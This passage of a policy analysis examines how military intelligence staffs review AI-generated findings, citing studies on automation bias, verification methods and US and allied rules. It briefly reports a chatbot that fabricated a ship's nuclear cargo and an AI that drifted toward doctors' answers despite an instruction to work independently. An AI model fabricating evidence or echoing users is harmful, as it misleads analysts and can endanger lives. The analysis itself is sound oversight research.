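A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, with results up to 26 October 2026. The differences below are in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.5 would put the average person with AI ahead of about 69% of people without it.

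| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction for experiments from 2022 and 2023. The newer results do not support reading this as a sign that the gap was closing.

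The second row is less certain than the first. The 2026 analysis covers 420 papers, but only 54 experiments also tested AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI combination, because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the scores, and the higher of two scores usually includes some luck. An armed force has to choose beforehand, often for questions whose answers it will never learn.

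Results also vary widely around the averages, depending on the task. In one experiment covered by the 2024 analysis, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. If so, a reviewer needs to be good at the intelligence question itself, and general caution about AI is a poor substitute for that skill.

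In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This result is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

### Opening the cited source

An analyst who opens the report behind an AI answer can see whether it supports the claim. This check can catch fabricated and misread evidence, such as the nuclear cargo a chatbot reportedly attributed to a Chinese ship.

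In an experiment described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI tool that was wrong half the time. When the tool gave no explanation, adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. But 189 participants never clicked on a link. Those who did spent about two minutes on each question, while the others spent about one. When the AI was wrong, people who had clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not. This may be partly because careful people click more. Most answers were still wrong after a click, although the sources were mostly accurate.

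Other studies found similarly little checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of every platform studied clicked on or hovered over references less than 25% of the time. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked a single citation in 24 of 96 cases.

A staff could therefore require analysts to open the source of every claim in a report. If each check took a minute, a briefing with 30 claims would take half an hour longer, or more if the documents were long. Checking sources will not help if the source itself is wrong, as the official record of the school in Minab was.

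### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

The analyst writes down her own answer before looking at the tool's answer, to avoid anchoring on it. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), methods of this kind have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three such methods failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

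In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 doctors to compare answering before consulting an AI with using it from the start. Doctors who answered first scored 82% and those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The trial provides no evidence that answering first improves accuracy, but it was a weak test of whether doing so protects against bad advice, because the AI alone scored at least 87% and following it usually helped.

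The doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, or 11.5 minutes in all. They also had to paste their answers into the tool along with the case. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI then leaned towards the doctors' answers, despite an instruction to work independently. A military tool should finish its answer before it receives the analyst's.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) proposes a less demanding version for targeting. The software shows the analyst the AI's recommendation but hides its confidence score until she has recorded a first judgement. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, has not tested the proposal.

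Either version works better when the tool draws conclusions than when it searches for reports. An analyst can't assess the reports until someone or something has found them, and if she has to read them all first, the tool saves her no time.

### Showing contrary evidence and where it came from

Talbert worries most that a commander may see one proposed target and never learn that there were others. He wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, even if this takes more time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar proposal called evaluative AI, in which the tool gives evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one.

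The evidence for such displays is mixed. In the experiment with source links, participants agreed with 70% of the AI's wrong answers when its explanation happened to contradict itself, and with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Visible contradictions may therefore make people more careful, but the two kinds of explanation came from different questions, which could also account for the difference.

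*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were hardly more accurate. A table of evidence for and against each explanation resembles analysis of competing hypotheses, which has done little for accuracy. Making checking easier may be more promising. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. The contradicting sentence should therefore be one click away, in its original wording.

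One recommendation, which has not been tested, is to show analysts where each report came from. The display would group three articles that copy one report and count them as one source, which addresses circular reporting. Most of the extra work would fall to the people who have to record each report's origin without exposing informants.

### Requiring the tool to abstain

Abstention spares the reviewer a convincing false answer. But frequent gaps could annoy users or teach them to trust every answer they do get.

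In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people each make eight financial decisions. The AI gave one group no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two.

| Share who accepted the later advice | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38% | 53% |
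| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The fall in the second row could be due to chance. The increase among self-rated experts is encouraging for analysts, who often distrust advice. But the advice always pointed to a good option, so the experiment could not show whether people would also accept more wrong advice. In cases where the AI abstained for one group, it recommended an alternative to the other group, sometimes to people who had already chosen an equally good option, which may have irritated the experts.

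The researchers made the AI abstain at random, so they did not test whether abstention reduces errors. Whether it does depends on whether a tool abstains on the questions it would get wrong. Each abstention also sends the question back to an analyst, who needs time to answer it.

### Reporting reliability for this task

Separate accuracy figures for each task help analysts judge how far to trust each kind of output. Suppose a tool labels 98% of Arabic place names correctly but attributes only 70% of attacks to the right group. A single accuracy figure would lead analysts to trust the place names too little or the attributions too much.

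A staff cannot judge from accuracy alone how much review a tool needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, the first system would need 96 more checks per 1,000 findings. The two systems probably differed in how well they identified their own doubtful answers.

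*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People were more likely to outperform both their own first answers and the AI when the adviser's confidence separated them better.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking more of a tool's output when the tool has a worse record of failure. It tells students to verify every reference that a general chatbot writes, but only a quarter of the data that a specialised tool extracts from documents. The course has not tested these figures, and an intelligence staff would need its own. To produce them, the staff would have to test the tool on past cases with known answers, and repeat the tests whenever the tool or the type of report changes. CSET similarly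 recommends recertifying units at regular intervals.

### Adding a second reader

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without having seen the AI's answer.

The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing judgements on subjects such as skin cancer and fake news. The procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and it made better use of correct advice. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second reader sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people given the advice directly adopted it only 34% of the time. The procedure needed a second reader in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

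When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. People and AI often made the same mistake, so either nobody called a second reader or the second reader repeated the mistake. The overall gain depended on the AI being right in 77% of cases. Going by the published figures, the gain would disappear if the AI were right only about half the time, which is possible for contested intelligence questions.

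Having a second AI system check the work is cheaper than having a person do it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which take up reviewers' time and would probably increase with every system added.

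For strikes, Talbert recommends that the person who finds a target not be the one who approves it. This separation is already common in the US armed forces, but it takes more staff and can cause delay. The approval counts as a second reading in Berger's sense only if the approver sees more than the finder's conclusion.

### Training, logs and protected time

CSET recommends training operators in a tool's limits, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations. The training is meant to reduce both blind acceptance and blanket rejection. Kahn also sees training as a strength of armed forces, which have more control over their users than companies do. The West Point cadets' results fit this view but do not prove it.

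A single course may not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that vigilance fades quickly. A staff might maintain it by planting known errors in routine work. This is also untested, and it would mean spending time on false material and risking that some of it escapes into real reports.

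**Logging** shows whether analysts follow a tool too much or too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that counting agreement is not enough, because people may have reached the same answer on their own. A useful log contains the analyst's first answer, the AI's answer and the final one. It also needs the correct answer, known from planted errors or later events, to show whether the analyst was right to overrule the AI. Software can record most of this easily, but someone has to analyse it. CSET recommends recording errors by both systems and users. In March 2026, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users.

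**Protected time** is meant to keep reviewers from approving an item because the next one is waiting. The evidence for it is indirect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task, but finding the defect may itself have taken the extra time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The findings that are hardest to verify may therefore get the least scrutiny unless a staff reserves time for them.

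Talbert suggests an officer should explain in one sentence why a target qualifies, and pause if she can't. He also wants rejecting a target to take no more clicks than approving it. He has tested neither idea, and he warns that officers under pressure may come to give the sentence by rote. Protecting time for review means the staff answers fewer questions, which a commander has to accept beforehand.

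### Two hundred findings and eight hours

Suppose an AI tool produces 200 findings about the fuel depot attack, such as who owns a building or which truck passed a checkpoint, and ten of them are wrong. Checking a finding takes six minutes and, if the finding is wrong, catches the error 80% of the time.

Checking every finding takes 20 hours and catches eight errors on average. The staff has eight hours, enough to check 80 findings. A random selection of 80 will contain about four errors, and reviewers will catch about three of them.

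Now the tool flags 50 findings as contested because its sources disagree, and these contain eight of the ten errors. Reviewers need five hours to check these 50 findings and catch about six of the eight errors. They can use the other three hours to check a random sample of 30 unflagged findings.

These flags fail when the sources agree on something false. Suppose several reports have copied from an old property register that still lists the militia as the owner of buildings it sold years ago. The tool finds that the reports agree, so it leaves six false findings unflagged. The 50 flagged findings now contain only two errors.

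| Review | Hours | Errors caught if the flags cover 8 | Errors caught if the flags cover 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 findings | 20 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 80 at random | 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| The 50 flagged | 5 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| The 50 flagged and 30 others at random | 8 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

In the last column, checking the flagged findings catches fewer errors than checking 50 findings at random, which would catch two in the same five hours. The flags help only if they cover more than 2.5 of the ten errors, the average number in 50 random findings.

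The table also assumes that reviewers check against an independent source. If they only consult the register again, they will confirm all six false findings. Even the full 20-hour review would then catch about three errors instead of eight.

The random sample protects the staff against this. It has about a two-in-three chance of exposing at least one of the six register errors, and one may be enough to raise doubts about the register. If the tool also shows which findings depend on the register, the staff could check those instead of a random sample. If there were 30, checking them would take the same three hours and catch about five of the six register errors, bringing the total caught to more than six. In practice, finding an independent source such as a recent photograph might take much longer than the six minutes allowed for each finding.

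*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food aid payments, also found an advantage in mixed review. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review.

### Which tasks need a full human assessment?

Light review is suitable when a tool has a good test record on the task, a person can spot an error quickly and a mistake is easy to reverse. In a full human assessment, an analyst reads the important original reports and records her own probability estimate and confidence before seeing the AI's conclusion.

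| Task | Suitable review |
|---|---|
| Sorting reports, labelling names, rough translation to decide what to read | Random samples |
| Facts and summaries that go into a report | Open the source of every claim used |
| "No report mentions a second launch site" | A separate search and a sample of low-ranked reports |
| Who was responsible, which source to believe, what an opponent intends | Full human assessment |
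| Proposing a target for attack | Full assessment, a recent independent source and a second person |

The omissions in the third row need a separate check because there is no cited passage to open. Litvak's results are also a reason not to rely on a second AI system to catch them.

How a finding will be used matters as much as the type of task. If a place name is wrong on a map that helps an analyst choose what to read, she loses a few minutes. The same mistake in a target's coordinates could kill people. A person should therefore check a finding again when it moves from a search screen into a report, and once more when someone wants to act on it.

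The meta-analyses suggest an objection to the last two rows, because people can reduce accuracy when AI is better than they are at a task. When the outcomes of forecasts soon become known, a staff can test whether the tool is more accurate than its analysts, and if it is, they should not casually overrule it. But a staff will rarely have a record of confirmed answers to questions like who fired the rockets, and a person still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable before anyone shoots back.

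## Do current rules require that kind of review?

Current rules require only parts of that review. US intelligence analysts must describe their sources and state their uncertainty, and US agencies must test their AI tools. But the Pentagon's main rule on human judgement covers weapons, not the analysis that leads up to a strike. Allied and international texts are often broader, but most are not binding.

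### Analysts must rate their sources, with or without AI

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and sets standards for their written analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The standards date from 2007, and directors approved revisions in 2015 and 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. An amendment to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires agency heads to train analysts in the standards every year.

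Three of the nine standards are directly relevant to AI output. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, which can include whether the information is still current. They must explain how uncertain their main judgements are and assess alternative explanations. They also must not state a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

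The US probability scale has seven bands and NATO's has five. An 85% probability is "very likely" on the US scale but only "likely" on NATO's, so software that drafts reports for a multinational brigade has to use the right scale.

A companion directive on citations, number 206, requires analysts to add a numbered note whenever a judgement, an alternative explanation or a confidence level depends on a source, according to *Show Your Work*, a newsletter article by pangearesearch. Federal News Network reports that a newer standard covers citations of public and commercial information, including AI-powered services.

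These rules would catch many AI errors if analysts opened every source they cited, but an analyst can copy a reference from a chatbot's answer without opening the document. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo reportedly followed the standard format.

### Testing a tool is different from checking a report

The US defence act for 2026 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track their AI's performance, including its efficacy and safety. It also calls for tests of widely available models such as ChatGPT, as Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* explains. Agencies must also document each tool's limitations, according to the advocacy group ARI, but these records help only if analysts see them.

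Tech Policy Press calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance. President Trump has since withdrawn the Biden memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but it is unclear how much older guidance this ended. ODNI's *AI Ethics* page lists interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. ODNI's *ICD 505*, a separate directive on AI signed in January 2025, mainly concerns management. Under it, chief AI officers oversee the work in each agency and discuss risks in a council.

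The June 2026 memorandum requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to test AI systems, and it set a 120-day deadline for standard test methods and for a curriculum that covers AI's limitations. The clause that keeps commanders and agency heads accountable concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties rather than the quality of an assessment. The memorandum does not require anyone to check sources or state uncertainty. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which may contain stricter rules.

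The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials for an October report, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo that lacks the force of a department instruction, and the division that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

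The Pentagon has stricter rules for software developers. Since September, developers have had to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", get human approval for changes to safety-critical functions, and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The analytic standards have no equivalent for an AI summary of an informant's account. An intelligence staff could apply the same principle by treating each AI statement as unverified until someone has opened the source. That would be harder to enforce because analysts can rarely test an answer about who fired the rockets at the fuel depot the way developers can test a program by running it.

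### The weapons directive leaves out most of the analysis

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Lawfare points out that many people wrongly believe it bans certain weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the directive's central distinction is between autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

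Suppose a program wrongly identifies a workshop as the militia's rocket store, an officer approves the target, and a guided missile hits it. Because a person selected the target, the missile does not count as autonomous, however weak the evidence was. The directive's safeguards concern how the weapon behaves, and it behaved as intended. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that gathers information and proposes courses of action would fall under the policy.

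The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

Two drafts of the 2027 defence bill would go further. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House committee's version would extend the policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including target development. That would clearly cover a program that nominates targets, but it might not cover a general search tool, even if a staff used it to decide whom to fire back at, because its makers didn't intend it for that purpose.

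The Senate committee's version is more detailed. It would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, tests under realistic conditions, and a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The repository could be especially useful because public errors alone can't be used to calculate an error rate. But the office responsible for the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

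Both committees approved their drafts in June. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither draft appears to have become law. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still described support for another part of the bill as uncertain.

### Allied rules cover more uses of AI but often bind less

The 2010s draft of NATO's intelligence procedures comes closest to the US analytic standards, because it also covers source quality, probability and confidence. As doctrine, it guides allied staffs but does not have the force of law. Its rating system was designed for original reports, so an AI summary could keep the B2 rating of an informant's report but omit the doubts the informant expressed.

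NATO also adopted six principles for responsible AI use in 2021. They include traceability and reliability, which means testing a system for a defined use throughout its life. The principles are a political commitment by the allies and cover military AI in general.

The UK Ministry of Defence has turned similar principles into internal rules. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI from development to use and makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for it. It deals mainly with whether a system is safe and dependable, so a British analyst still needs separate professional standards for weighing one informant's account against another's.

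The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States initiated and more than 50 states have endorsed, says states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It explicitly covers decision support and the combining of intelligence data. However, it is not legally binding and doesn't specify how a state should show that its training works.

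A UN-backed expert group has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. Its 2025 draft covered weapons that can identify or select targets and attack them without human intervention. Even if states adopted that text as a treaty, it would not govern a program that only advises an officer.

| Rule | Status | Covers analysis? | Relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directives 203 and 206 | Binding on intelligence agencies | Yes | Source quality, citations, uncertainty, alternatives |
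| US defence act for 2026 | Law | Yes, the tools | Tested reliability, records of limitations |
| US memorandum of June 2026 | Binding on agencies | Yes, the tools | Tested reliability, training |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the Pentagon | No, weapons | Tested reliability, human judgement over force |
| House draft for 2027 | Not law | Planning and target development | Details left largely to the Pentagon |
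| Senate draft for 2027 | Not law | Target selection | Tested reliability, records, human supervision |
| NATO intelligence procedures | Doctrine | Yes | Source ratings, probability, confidence |
| NATO AI principles | Political commitment | Yes, the tools | Tested reliability, traceability |
| UK Publication 936 | Binding on the ministry | Yes, the tools | Tested reliability, records |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Yes, the tools | Tested reliability, auditable methods, training |
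| UN group's 2025 draft | Not binding | No, weapons | Human judgement and control |

None of these texts sets a minimum time for review. One set of rules may require an agency to measure a tool's accuracy, and another requires the analyst to state her uncertainty. But if the agency finds that the tool attributes only 70% of attacks correctly, no rule requires her to use that figure when she decides how sure she is or how many sources to open.

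### Is it enough if a human makes the final decision?

The Pentagon's usual answer to concerns about AI is that a person decides. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This principle has a practical advantage, because an officer who will have to answer for a wrong strike has a reason to demand better evidence.

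But she can only question what she can see, and she can't tell from the words "likely the militia" that the judgement rests on a label software gave to a truck in a video. If software carries out three steps behind that sentence, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. The officer's approval won't correct the errors in the other 14% of cases unless she or someone before her looks at the video. Even if nobody does, the official's statement will still be true, because a human made the decision.

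Automation may also remove checks that no rule required. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. If two people and a program replace a large planning staff, fewer people will be there to point out outdated information, such as a workshop that changed hands last year.

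US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 but not published, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That assurance would protect civilians better if it also covered the decision that information is good enough to act on.

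### When review costs lives

Armed forces have a serious objection to stricter rules because an enemy can attack while the staff is still checking. Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily. He expects restrictions to be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September memo on drone defences tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The memo doesn't cover intelligence analysis, but the same reasoning applies.

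Suppose the staff is 90% sure that it has found the rocket crew. Another volley would kill four soldiers on average, and a strike on the wrong building would kill 20 civilians. A half-hour review would catch a wrong target 80% of the time, so it would save 1.6 civilian lives on average (0.1 × 0.8 × 20). The number of soldiers the delay would kill on average depends on how likely the crew is to fire during that half-hour.

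| Chance of another volley during the review | Average lives lost by waiting | Average lives saved by the review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.6 |

(Waiting costs lives only if the target is right, so the first row is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4.)

By this calculation, the objection is correct in the second case, although the law of war may still require further checks before a strike. The calculation gives soldiers' and civilians' lives equal weight and leaves out the chance that a reviewer rejects the right target. Still, it shows why requiring the same review time for every decision would be a bad rule.

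Delay is a much weaker objection to reviewing targets that a staff selects days or weeks ahead, because half an hour rarely gives the enemy an opportunity. Much intelligence analysis isn't tied to an immediate strike either. For urgent cases, a rule for AI output could follow NATO's practice of passing on unprocessed material with a warning. The analyst would send the assessment on time, list the sources nobody had opened, and lower her confidence accordingly. The commander could then decide whether to act on it or wait.
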